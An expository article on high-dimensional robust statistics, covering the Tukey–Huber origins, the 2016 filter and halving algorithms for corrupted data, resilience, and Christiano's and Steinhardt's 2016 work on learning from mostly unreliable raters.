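# High-dimensional robust statistics since 2016 and the AI safety researchers who worked on it

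## What robust statistics is and why high dimensions stopped it

Robust statistics studies how to draw accurate conclusions from data when part of the data is wrong. The bad data may come from typing errors, faulty instruments, a second population mixed in by accident, or a person who wants to mislead. John Tukey and Peter Huber founded the field in the 1960s. For the next fifty years, its methods worked well on a single column of numbers, but every known method for data with many columns was either inaccurate or too slow to run. In 2016, computer scientists found accurate methods for such data that were fast enough to run, and some of the people who built on this result were also worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

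### The mean, the covariance matrix and one bad point

Much of the theory concerns the simple task of estimating an average. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, treats this task as the prototype of statistical inference because more complex procedures include averaging. Examples are linear regression and gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks.

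Suppose a researcher measures the height and weight of a thousand adults and plots each person as a dot, with height on the horizontal axis and weight on the vertical. Taller people tend to weigh more, so the dots form a tilted oval cloud. The mean is the point where the cloud would balance, and its coordinates are the average height and average weight.

The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape. For height and weight, it is a two-by-two table. The diagonal holds the variance of each measurement, which is its average squared distance from the mean. The other two cells both hold the covariance, which is positive when height and weight tend to rise together. The matrix also gives the variance in any other direction. If Σ is the matrix and v is an arrow of length one, the variance along v is vᵀΣv. The variance is greatest along the oval's long axis. This direction is called the top eigenvector,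 and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue.

If each person has d measurements, the data has dimension d. The mean then has d coordinates, and the covariance matrix has d rows and d columns. Both are defined the same way for any d, even when the data can't be drawn. For genetic records or digital images, d can be many thousands.

The ordinary average is hard to beat on clean data. If n points come from a d-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance one in every direction, the sample average typically lies within about √(d/n) of the true mean, and no other method achieves a better rate. But a single wrong entry can ruin the average. The measurements 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean of 10.4 and a median, or middle value, of 10. If someone types 1,200 instead of 12, the mean jumps to 248 while the median stays at 10. Shifting one of n points by a distance t shifts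 the mean by t/n, and whoever changes the point can make t as large as they like.

### Tukey, Huber and the breakdown point

Gross errors like that one are easy to spot, but Tukey showed that contamination too slight to notice also does harm. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the most efficient one for exactly Gaussian data, and Ronald Fisher's work had seemed to settle the debate about alternatives. In a 1960 paper, Tukey compared it with a cruder measure, the average absolute distance from the mean, on a Gaussian population mixed with small amounts of a second one that had the same mean and three times the standard deviation. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes the comparison. On pure data the cruder measure is only 88 percent as efficient, so it needs roughly 14 percent more data for the same precision. But it is more efficient than the standard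 deviation once about two points in a thousand come from the wider population. (Tukey printed a threshold ten times higher, which Huber later corrected.) No statistician could detect so small an admixture by inspecting a sample of ordinary size.

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, wrote that others, including Arthur Eddington in 1914, had noticed parts of the problem, but that Tukey was apparently the first to see it in general. Huber supplied a theory in 1964. He assumed that a fraction ε of the observations follows some unknown distribution, and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over all symmetric contaminations of that size. This estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises small deviations by their square, as the mean does, and large ones only in proportion to their size, as the median does. According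 to CHANCE's *The Role of Robust Statistics in Private Data Analysis*, Huber's paper set the foundations of the field, although robustness never became the dominant view of statistics.

The breakdown point, a simpler measure of robustness, followed. It is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the concept to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For a sample of n points, the breakdown point is k/n, where k is the smallest number of points whose replacement can change the estimate without limit. It is 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

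One half is also the upper limit for any estimator that shifts with the data when every point shifts by the same amount. Davies and Gather illustrate why with a small sample that contains 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, along with the same three values plus some huge number. The two clusters are identical except for their location, so the sample gives no way to tell which one is genuine.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite, so the error can still be large. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50 percent was as foolish as uncritically using methods that break down below 5 percent.

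### What the adversary may do

A claim about the worst case must specify exactly what an adversary can see and change. Security researchers call this a threat model, and robust statistics has two main ones.

In Huber contamination, each data point comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution chosen by an adversary with probability ε. The adversary must fix this distribution before seeing any data and can only add points. Most work since 2016 uses a model with a stronger adversary, called ε-corruption or strong contamination, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. In this model, n points are drawn at random from the distribution of interest. The adversary inspects them all and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The algorithm then receives the altered set without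 being told which points were replaced. The remaining original points are the inliers, and the adversary's points are the outliers.

An adversary can distort an average just by deleting data. One who controls 5 percent of a thousand height measurements can remove the fifty tallest people. Every remaining entry is true, but their average is about a tenth of a standard deviation too low. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019), the journal version of one of the 2016 papers, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues attribute the model's difficulty to the adversary's ability to choose deletions that offset the traces of the insertions. They also put no limit on the adversary's computing power.

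Some error is then unavoidable, however much data one collects. If two Gaussian distributions have means roughly ε apart, an adversary can contaminate each so that the resulting mixtures are identical, and no algorithm can tell which mean is the true one. The best possible error is therefore proportional to ε, whereas on clean data it would shrink to zero as n grows.

Guarantees also require some assumption about the genuine data. For example, if only one lottery ticket in a hundred wins a prize, an adversary who controls 1 percent of the records can delete all the winners, and the remaining records give no information about the average payout. Researchers rule this out by assuming that the genuine data are Gaussian, or at least that their variance is bounded in every direction.

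### The impasse before 2016

For one-dimensional Gaussian data, the median is fast to compute and has an error of about 1/√n + ε, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The obvious extension to d dimensions is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is then off by about ε, and by Pythagoras's theorem these d errors can combine into a total error of ε√d.

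With 10,000 dimensions and 1 percent of the data corrupted, ε√d is 1, a full standard deviation, while the error achievable in principle is around 0.01. With a million dimensions, ε√d is 10. The error would stay below one standard deviation in a million dimensions only if fewer than about one point in a thousand were corrupted.

Discarding suspicious points does not help much either. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, explain why with a geometric fact that has no counterpart in two dimensions. Nearly all the points of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at almost the same distance from the mean, about √d, so they resemble a thin shell around it. An adversary can place all the outliers at one spot on the shell. Each outlier is then at an ordinary distance from the mean, so examining points one at a time gives no reason to reject it. Together, the outliers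 shift the average towards their spot by ε√d. They can be detected only as a group, because they increase the variance along the line from the mean to that spot. The filter algorithm of 2016 uses this increase.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, shows that a high breakdown point does not guarantee accuracy. It is quick to compute and has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, but an adversary who places the outliers off to one side can still cause an error of order ε√d.

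One known generalisation of the median, which Tukey proposed in 1975, did keep its accuracy in high dimensions. In two dimensions, the depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of any line through it. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. In d dimensions, flat surfaces of dimension d − 1 replace the lines. Changing a fraction ε of the data changes the depth of any point by at most ε, whatever the dimension, and for Gaussian data the median's error is about √(d/n) + ε.

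Trying many angles works in the plane, but the number of directions worth trying grows exponentially with the dimension. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related brute-force method that needs on the order of 2ᵈ directions in d dimensions, or about 10³⁰ when d is 100. Computing the Tukey median exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every dataset would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Faster approximations lost accuracy as the dimension rose. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no one who had computed the Tukey median of a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions.

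Statisticians with high-dimensional data therefore had to choose between a fast answer whose error grew with the dimension and an accurate one that no computer would finish calculating. Huber complained about this in a 1997 retrospective, where he doubted that any recently proposed robust technique could handle even a regression problem with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes the retrospective as a call to action.

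NP-hardness concerns worst-case datasets, but in the ε-corruption model most of the points are random draws from a well-behaved distribution. It took decades to find a way to use that regularity to get around the obstacle. Two groups did so in 2016, one led by Diakonikolas and the other consisting of Lai, Rao and Vempala, who published *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*.

### Worst cases in training data and in later inputs

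An adversary can attack a machine learning system at two different times. The first is before or during training, when somebody may tamper with the examples it learns from. This is called data poisoning, and Diakonikolas and Kane name it as one of the practical reasons for studying robust estimation. The theorems above apply to it fairly directly, because the outliers are a limited share of a large dataset and the genuine majority constrains the answer.

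After training, a system may receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Aditi Raghunathan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the examples of self-driving cars that come upon unexpected construction zones and medical prediction systems whose hospitals change their equipment. An adversary can also search for an input on which the system fails. An honest majority of inputs offers no protection here, since a single input may be enough to cause an accident. A guarantee against poisoned data therefore doesn't cover later inputs, and a model trained on flawless data can still fail on a rare one. A backdoor combines both problems, because the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later sets it off with a chosen trigger.

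Machine learning researchers usually measure progress by average performance on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases. A system that fails on one input in a thousand scores 99.9 percent. That is excellent if future inputs resemble the test cases, but it gives no protection against an opponent who can supply the failing input every time. A worst-case guarantee, by contrast, is a bound that holds whatever the adversary does within the threat model. It can lead to caution against attacks that nobody will attempt, as with the statistician who gives up 12 percent efficiency on clean data, and it no longer applies once an adversary does something outside the threat model. Benchmarks can also be run on systems far too complicated for anyone to prove a theorem about.

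Jacob Steinhardt worked on learning from corrupted data and also wrote about the risks of advanced AI. He wrote the introduction that Communications of the ACM printed with the 2021 account of the algorithms. Paul Christiano worked on unreliable human ratings and later looked for alignment methods that would hold up in the worst case. Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Did their colleagues welcome the worst-case work on data but resist the worst-case work on AI, and if so, why?

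## The 2016 algorithms for a small corrupted fraction

Two groups independently broke the impasse with papers released in April 2016. One was Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart. The other was Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech.

Neither group tried to find every outlier. Outliers that lie at an ordinary distance from the mean in random directions may be impossible to tell from inliers, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, an adversary can move the average far only if many outliers lie in roughly the same direction from the mean, and those outliers raise the variance.

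### Why a shifted mean means extra variance

Suppose the inliers have variance one in every direction and a fraction ε of the points are outliers. Pick a direction v, record only how far each point lies along it, and suppose the outliers move the average along v by δ. Because they are only a fraction ε of the data, they must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average. The average of a set of squares is at least the square of the average, so their average squared distance from the true mean is at least (δ/ε)². Multiplying by their share of the data gives their contribution to the variance, which is at least

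ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε.

With 1 percent outliers, for example, a shift of 0.1 adds about 1 to the variance and so doubles it.

This calculation measures distances from the true mean, which the algorithm doesn't know. Diakonikolas and Kane use an exact formula for the variance around the sample mean:

variance along v = (1 − ε) × (inlier variance) + ε × (outlier variance) + ε(1 − ε)D²

Here D is the gap along v between the inlier mean and the outlier mean. If the inliers still average to the true mean, D is δ/ε and the last term is (1 − ε)δ²/ε, slightly less than before. The adversary can do little to cancel this term, because the outliers' own variance can't be negative and deleting a fraction ε of Gaussian inliers lowers the inlier variance only by an amount of order ε log(1/ε).

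The algorithms use this fact in reverse. If no direction has much more variance than it should, the sample mean must be close to the true mean. More precisely, if the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1 + λ, the error for Gaussian data is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε) + √(ελ). This check is fast, unlike the search for the Tukey median, because standard software finds the top eigenvector quickly even in thousands of dimensions.

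### An example in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose d = 10,000, the true mean is zero, the covariance is the identity (variance one in every direction, with no correlations), ε = 0.1, and there is enough data to ignore sampling noise. A typical inlier then lies about √d = 100 from the mean, and nearly all lie between 97 and 103 from it.

An adversary places every outlier at one point, also 100 from the mean, so their length is typical. The sample mean moves by 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the variance along the line to that point becomes

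0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100² = 900.9.

The largest eigenvalue is therefore about 901 when it should be 1.

If that line is one of the coordinate axes, the coordinate-wise median hardly moves, because only one coordinate is affected. To defeat this median, an adversary would put the corrupted points where every coordinate is 1, which is also 100 from the mean. The median in each coordinate then moves to about 0.14, the value that exceeds five-ninths of the inliers. Over 10,000 coordinates, these errors combine into a total error of 0.14 × √10,000 = 14.

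A subtler adversary places the outliers only 3 from the mean along v and makes them look like inliers in every other direction. Their lengths are again typical. The sample mean moves by 0.3, and the variance along v rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 1.71. This rise is much smaller, but the variance still differs from 1 more along v than in any other direction.

### The filter, step by step

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows for Gaussian data with identity covariance.

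1. Discard any point that is extremely far from more than a fraction 2ε of the others. With high probability, this removes no inliers.
2. Compute the sample mean, the covariance matrix and the direction v in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is below a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the sample mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the sample mean along v. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times more points than a Gaussian would produce, remove all the points beyond it, and return to step 2.

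A suitable cut-off always exists in step 4. If the number of points beyond every distance were close to what a Gaussian allows, adding up the squared distances would give a variance close to 1, and the algorithm would have stopped at step 3. The algorithm removes several times more points than the small number of inliers that can lie beyond the cut-off, so most of the removed points are outliers. Each round therefore brings the remaining set closer to the original data, and the number of rounds is at most roughly proportional to d.

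The 2016 filter removes some inliers, which is acceptable as long as it removes more outliers. Klivans and colleagues had already used the top eigenvector to find outliers in 2009, in work on classification, but they removed only points that were certain to be outliers. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this caution is why the earlier method's error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

One round of filtering defeats the first attack in the example. The inliers cluster around −10 and the outliers sit at +90, measured along v from the sample mean. With the constants in the published algorithm, the cut-off falls between about 32 and 90, so the filter removes every outlier and keeps every inlier.

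Under the subtle attack, the published rule would find no cut-off and remove nothing, so the error would stay at 0.3. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the error by an unspecified constant times ε√log(1/ε), where ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.15 here. A tighter cut-off, 2.5 from the sample mean, would remove all the outliers and fewer than 2 percent of the inliers, reducing the error to about 0.03.

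The factor √log(1/ε) comes from deletions. The most extreme fraction ε of a Gaussian lies roughly √(2 log(1/ε)) from its mean, so an adversary who deletes those points on one side moves the mean by about ε√log(1/ε). Deleting extreme inliers also lowers the variance, which leaves room for outliers that raise it again.

Data that aren't Gaussian may have many genuine extreme values, and the filter then has no known tail to compare them with. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues handled this case by choosing the cut-off at random, so that a point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance along v. When the variance is far too high, outliers account for most of the total squared distance, so the filter removes more outliers than inliers on average. This method assumes only that the inliers' variance is at most some σ² in every direction. Its error is of order σ√ε, and no method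 can improve on that by more than a constant factor under this assumption alone. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for ε√log(1/ε).

### Weights and a separation oracle

Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a second algorithm, which assigns weights to the points instead of deleting them. The weights add up to 1, and no weight may be much larger than 1/n, so the algorithm can't give zero weight to most of the data. The ideal weights are equal for all the inliers and zero for all the outliers. By the argument above, any permitted weights that keep the variance close to 1 in every direction give a weighted average close to the true mean.

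If the true mean were known, finding such weights would be a convex optimisation problem. For a fixed centre, the weighted variance in each direction is a linear function of the weights, so the acceptable weights form a convex set. This means that every point on the straight line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, which makes fast search possible. But the centre is the true mean, which the algorithm is trying to find.

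A separation oracle avoids this circularity. It takes proposed weights and either accepts them or returns a linear inequality that the ideal weights satisfy and the proposed ones violate. The oracle computes the weighted mean and covariance matrix and finds the direction v with the most abnormal variance. If that variance is close enough to 1, the oracle accepts the weights. If it is too high, the inequality requires the average squared distance along v, measured from the current weighted mean, to be lower than it is under the proposed weights.

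In the first attack above, equal weights put the mean 10 away from the truth and give an average squared distance of 901. Under the ideal weights, the average squared distance from the same wrong centre would be 1 + 10² = 101. The inequality therefore excludes the equal weights and keeps the ideal ones, even though the oracle has no access to the true mean. This works in general because an excess variance of λ implies that the centre is wrong by at most about √(ελ). Measuring from the wrong centre then adds only about ελ to the average squared distance under the ideal weights, which is much less than λ.

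The ellipsoid method, a classical optimisation algorithm, uses the oracle to search for the ideal weights. It keeps a region that contains them, queries the oracle at the region's centre, discards the part that the inequality excludes and repeats. The number of steps is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but the method is slow in practice. The weighting algorithm at first needed less data than the filter, but a better analysis of the filter in 2017 removed most of this advantage.

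### Lai, Rao and Vempala's halving method

Lai and colleagues used the same link between mean and variance differently. They pointed out that outliers may shift the mean in a direction other than the one with the greatest variance. In the 10,000-dimensional example, an adversary could put 1 percent of the data along the first axis, split equally between +100 and −100, and 9 percent at +20 along the second. The outliers on the first axis raise the variance there by about 100 without moving the mean. Those on the second move the mean by 1.8 but raise the variance along that axis by only about 33. The filter removes the outliers on the first axis first and finds the others in a later round.

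The halving method first discards points that lie unusually far from the coordinate-wise median, or gives them less weight. This limits the total variance that outliers can add across all d directions, so they can raise it a lot in only some of them. The algorithm then ranks the eigenvectors by variance and splits the space into two halves. The sample mean is accurate in the low-variance half, with an error of order ε for Gaussian data with identity covariance. The algorithm keeps that part of the estimate, projects the data onto the other half and repeats the process. About 13 halvings reduce 10,000 dimensions to one, where an ordinary median provides the rest of the estimate.

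Each halving adds an error of order ε in a new set of directions, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error is of order ε√log d. This grows very slowly with the dimension. For d = 10,000, √log d is about 3, whereas the √d in the error of earlier fast methods is 100. Lai and colleagues reported that their program took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

The halving method of Lai and colleagues also works for a broader range of distributions than the first version of the filter, which relied on Gaussian tails or similarly specific families. It needs only bounded fourth moments, which means that along any direction, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean can't be too large compared with the square of the variance. Under that assumption and equal variance in every direction, its error is of order ε^(3/4)√log d, and Lai and colleagues showed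 that no algorithm can do better than order ε^(3/4). But Diakonikolas's group allowed a stronger adversary, proving their results for ε-corruption, while the halving method's guarantee was for Huber contamination.

### When the covariance is unknown too

The example assumed that the correct variance was 1 in every direction. Usually the covariance matrix is also unknown, and outliers can distort estimates of it. Both groups treated estimating it as another mean-estimation problem, with about d² coordinates, because each entry of the matrix is an average of products of two coordinates. Outliers that distort the estimate raise the variance of some quadratic function of the data, so an algorithm can search for that function as it searched for v, using averages of fourth powers instead of squares.

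Diakonikolas and colleagues combined the pieces into an algorithm for an arbitrary Gaussian:

1. Pair up the points and subtract one from the other in each pair. The unknown mean cancels, though the corrupted fraction may double.
2. Estimate the covariance from these differences.
3. Use the estimate to rescale the original data so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction.
4. Estimate the mean of the rescaled data.

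They measured error in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their estimated Gaussian is within O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)) of the true one, where O(·) hides a constant factor that doesn't depend on the dimension d. The algorithm needs about d²/ε² data points, ignoring logarithmic factors. The task would take about that many even with clean data, since a covariance matrix has roughly d²/2 separate entries. The original 2016 analysis needed about d³/ε² points, and they reduced the d³ to d² the following year.

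Total variation is a demanding measure when the variance differs greatly between directions. If a Gaussian has a standard deviation of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, an error of 1 hardly matters in the first direction but is one standard deviation in the second. The bounds of Lai and colleagues for an unknown covariance depend on the largest variance in any direction, so they allow errors that are large compared with the spread in directions with small variance. They also grow with √ε instead of ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For data known to be Gaussian, the bounds of Diakonikolas's group are therefore stronger.

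### Resilience

These proofs address together whether the corrupted data still contain enough information to find the mean and whether a fast algorithm can do so. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) separated the two questions in *Resilience*. Jacob Steinhardt was then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his funding for the paper included a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

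A set of points is (σ, ε)-resilient around a centre μ if deleting up to a fraction ε of the points, no matter which ones are deleted, leaves the rest with an average within σ of μ. The lottery tickets in the previous section fail this test, while Gaussian data pass it with σ of order ε√log(1/ε).

Resilience is enough to recover the mean, by a short argument. Suppose that (1 − ε)n of the n points are genuine and that they form a resilient set S. Search through all subsets of size (1 − ε)n until one of them, S′, is also resilient with the same σ. The search must succeed, since S itself qualifies. Each set leaves out only εn points, so S and S′ share at least (1 − 2ε)n points. These shared points are a large part of both sets, so their average is within σ of the centre of S and also within σ of the centre of S′. The two centres are therefore at most 2σ apart, even if S′ contains many outliers.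 (The shared points make up a fraction 1 − ε/(1 − ε) of each set, so the sets need to be resilient to deletions of ε/(1 − ε), slightly more than ε.)

This search is infeasible because even 100 points with ε = 0.1 give about 17 trillion subsets to check, and the number grows exponentially with n. But the argument works for any ε below one half, and it doesn't rely on Gaussians, eigenvectors or even the usual notion of distance. It reduces a statistical problem to the computational problem of finding one large resilient set. Steinhardt and colleagues extended the argument to data that are mostly false, where the best an algorithm can do is offer several candidate answers.

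They then related resilience to the variance used by fast algorithms. Data with bounded variance are resilient, but the converse is false, since a resilient set may contain a few points that make its variance very large. However, if a set remains resilient when half its points are deleted, it contains a core of at least half the points whose variance is bounded in every direction, by an amount that does not grow with the dimension. They called this result "quite striking", and it fails if third moments replace the variance. They used it to build a polynomial-time algorithm for ε up to one quarter, which also works for some other ways of measuring distance. Its error is of order √ε, so it trades some accuracy on Gaussian data for this generality.

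### The experiments of 2017

The 2017 paper *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* claimed that the filter was practical, but only after changes. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be useless if its constants are too large, and Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of their 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases, including the subtle attack above. They therefore measured distances along v from the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the cut-off by trial and error until the filter removed between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the data. Adjusting the cut-off this way requires a rough idea of ε, though in theory one can run the algorithm for many values of ε and compare the answers.

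In the first test, 90 percent of the points came from a Gaussian with identity covariance and 10 percent from a noise distribution designed to have no obvious outliers. The dimension ranged from 100 to 400, with 1,000 points per dimension, for a maximum of 400,000 points. Each method was judged by how much larger its error was than that of the ordinary average of the genuine points alone. Error grew with the dimension for the sample mean, the geometric median, simple pruning and RANSAC, a popular method based on random subsets. The filter did almost as well as averaging only the genuine points. The halving method had the second-smallest error, far below that of the remaining methods.

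The covariance test used 5 percent noise. It covered only 10 to 100 dimensions because the fourth-moment calculations ran out of memory. All the experiments ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, and for 100 dimensions the matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. In the higher dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001, while the halving method's was between 0.1 and 2.

The third test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In 2008, John Novembre and colleagues had found that plotting each person along the two directions of greatest variance in these data roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Diakonikolas's group added artificial noise points to a 20-dimensional version of the data. Ordinary analysis then no longer produced a recognisable map, even after simple pruning. The filter recovered most of it, and the halving method produced a similar but more distorted map.

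The filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, and the authors considered it reasonable for a robust algorithm to treat them as outliers. The method has this drawback because it removes points that differ from the majority in a shared direction, and a small group of real people can differ in this way just as an attacker's points can.

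The synthetic results are strong evidence that the filter's constants are small in practice. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because the researchers chose the noise, and an opponent who knew the tuned cut-offs might have chosen differently. The theorem covers every opponent, but its constants are too loose to predict the errors in these tests. The genetic test has no correct answer to compare with, so the researchers judged by eye that the filter's map was the best.

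### Limits on fast algorithms

For Gaussian data, slow methods reach the optimal error of order ε. The filter's error is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and 2.6 for ε = 0.001. This gap is small in practice, but it raises the question of whether every fast algorithm must have a larger error than the slow methods.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave evidence that it does in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016). A statistical-query algorithm requests averages over the whole distribution, such as the share of points whose first coordinate exceeds 2, and receives answers with a small error. It has no access to individual data points. Many standard methods can work this way, including the filter, which needs only means, covariances and the share of points beyond a cut-off. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved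 that any statistical-query algorithm needs more than polynomial time to improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε).

Their hard case starts with a Gaussian whose mean is shifted slightly along a secret direction. The adversary alters a small fraction of the distribution so that the mean, variance and several higher moments along that direction match those of an unshifted Gaussian. The data are exactly Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. A query gives almost no information unless it tests a direction close to the secret one, and in high dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

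The barrier depends on the adversary being able to delete points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a later algorithm that reaches an error of order ε in polynomial time when the adversary can only add points. It filters out points until only a few directions have suspicious variance, then searches those directions by brute force.

The lower bound also leaves open whether a fast algorithm of some other kind could achieve a smaller error. Proving that no such algorithm exists would require proving that P is not equal to NP, the central conjecture of computational complexity. If P were equal to NP, the Tukey median, whose error is of order ε, would be fast to compute.

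Another open question is which are the most general families of distributions for the genuine data that allow nearly optimal error in polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues posed it in the 2019 version of their paper, though Pravesh Kothari and Steinhardt had already made progress on it in 2017. For a broad class of distributions that satisfy a geometric condition called the Poincaré inequality, they reduced the error from order √ε to order ε^(1−γ), where γ can be any positive number. Smaller values of γ give better accuracy but require more data and computing time.

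## Ratings from mostly unreliable people: two papers of 2016

The filter and the halving method work only when most of the data are genuine. A review website can't count on this, because a merchant can buy more fake reviews than honest customers write. In 2016, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt each published a paper on learning from people when most of them may be lying and working together. Both methods use information that the liars don't control. Christiano's uses each honest user's own experience, and the one by Steinhardt and two colleagues uses a few ratings by the person in charge.

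### Favours among strangers

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) begins with a community whose members can do each other favours. Suppose Alice loses 1 by doing a favour, and Bob has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 11 from it, an average gain of 1.1. Everyone gains if everyone always helps, but freeloaders can easily exploit such a community. When Bob reports no benefit, the other users can't tell whether Alice helped and was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is hiding what he received. In a large community, Alice and Bob may also never meet again, so neither can learn much about the other directly.

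The general model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users meet, and they interact only if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and sees only their own. Honest users follow the protocol and report their payoffs truthfully. The others may do anything, including coordinate their lies. Christiano assumes that users can broadcast messages and that nobody can impersonate anyone else.

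He compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned if they had known each other from the start and interacted only among themselves. Learning theorists call the shortfall regret. His main theorem bounds the expected regret by a constant times ρ∛(NT²), however many users are malicious and whatever they do.

The theorem holds simultaneously for every group that follows the protocol, so the algorithm does not need a definition of honesty. The theorem also covers choices among films or merchants, which the model treats as users who always agree to interact and gain nothing from it. Fans of horror films and fans of musicals can therefore share one system, and each group does almost as well as if it had picked the right films in advance and watched only those.

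Let k = T/N be the number of rounds per user and α the fraction of honest users. The loss per honest user is of order ρk^(2/3)/α, which doesn't depend on the size of the community. If k increases eightfold, this loss increases fourfold, while the gains from cooperation increase eightfold.

Christiano proved that no protocol can guarantee a total regret below order ρ√(NT). The proof uses a world in which every payoff is a coin flip. No strategy earns anything on average there, but afterwards one can always pick out a group whose members happened to do well with each other. This lower bound grows with √k per user, while the protocol achieves k^(2/3), so a gap remains for large k.

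### Why no honest group can do badly

Learning which interactions maximise the total reported payoff may not protect honest users, because a thousand fake accounts can report high payoffs that outweigh the honest users' losses. The algorithm must protect the honest group without knowing which of the 2ᴺ possible groups it is.

Christiano's solution is to learn changes to the current behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. The proof is easiest to follow for users choosing films. For each user and film, the system keeps a probability of letting the user watch that film. A learning algorithm then proposes "joins", which raise some of these probabilities towards 1, and "cuts", which lower others towards 0. The algorithm chooses changes that increase the total reported payoff, and a theorem guarantees that they do nearly as well as any fixed change applied in every round.

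Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, gives a simpler version of the proof:

1. The system picks a probability that the proposed change would leave as it is. Suppose the algorithm proposes to join with probability 0.3, to cut with probability 0.1 and otherwise to do nothing. The system then uses 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 is again 0.75.
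2. The algorithm's own changes therefore gain nothing. Since they do nearly as well as any fixed change, no fixed change could have gained much.
3. Now suppose that some honest group is doing far worse than it could. Consider the fixed change that joins its members to the films that suit them and cuts them off from all the others. This would greatly increase the group's payoff.
4. The change doesn't affect anyone outside the group, so the outsiders' reports, true or false, are the same with and without it. The total reported payoff would therefore rise by as much as the group's real payoff, which contradicts step 2.

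In the 2014 version, the probabilities changed slowly instead, so each change had almost no effect. In both versions, regret grows as T^(2/3). The learning algorithm avoids tracking 2ᴺ groups by storing only probabilities for pairs. It does this with semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, and so runs in polynomial time.

Favours need another mechanism, because they leave one person worse off and the other better off. Christiano gave each user a balance in an internal currency and counted changes in the logarithm of the balance as part of the payoff. As a user who only takes favours runs down their balance, the system gives less and less weight to their benefits. But a balance never reaches zero, so a lack of currency never forces the system to stop two honest people from helping each other.

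Christiano acknowledged that the protocol is far from practical. He estimated that with plausible parameters, each user would need tens of thousands of interactions, and that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds. The theorem limits the damage per malicious account, so an attacker who can easily create accounts can multiply the damage. Honest users could also gain in the short run by understating their payoffs, and he showed that no protocol with the same guarantee can remove this incentive in every case.

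### A manager with thousands of unreliable workers

Users in Christiano's model find out for themselves whether a choice was good, but *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies raters who may never find out. A manager wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as translated paragraphs or student essays, and has n workers to rate them. Only a fraction α of the workers are reliable, and the manager doesn't know which. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave.

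Companies often test workers on questions with known answers. Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out that this makes little sense for tasks such as drawing an interesting picture, which have many good answers. In their method, a manager instead rates a few randomly chosen items after all the workers have finished, so that workers who collude can't adapt to these ratings.

Two more quantities define the goal. The manager wants the best fraction β of the items, and accepts a selection whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Here ε measures accuracy, not the share of corrupted data.) With as many items as workers, the method succeeds with 99 percent probability if

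- each worker rates about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items, and
- the manager rates about 1/(βε²) items, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

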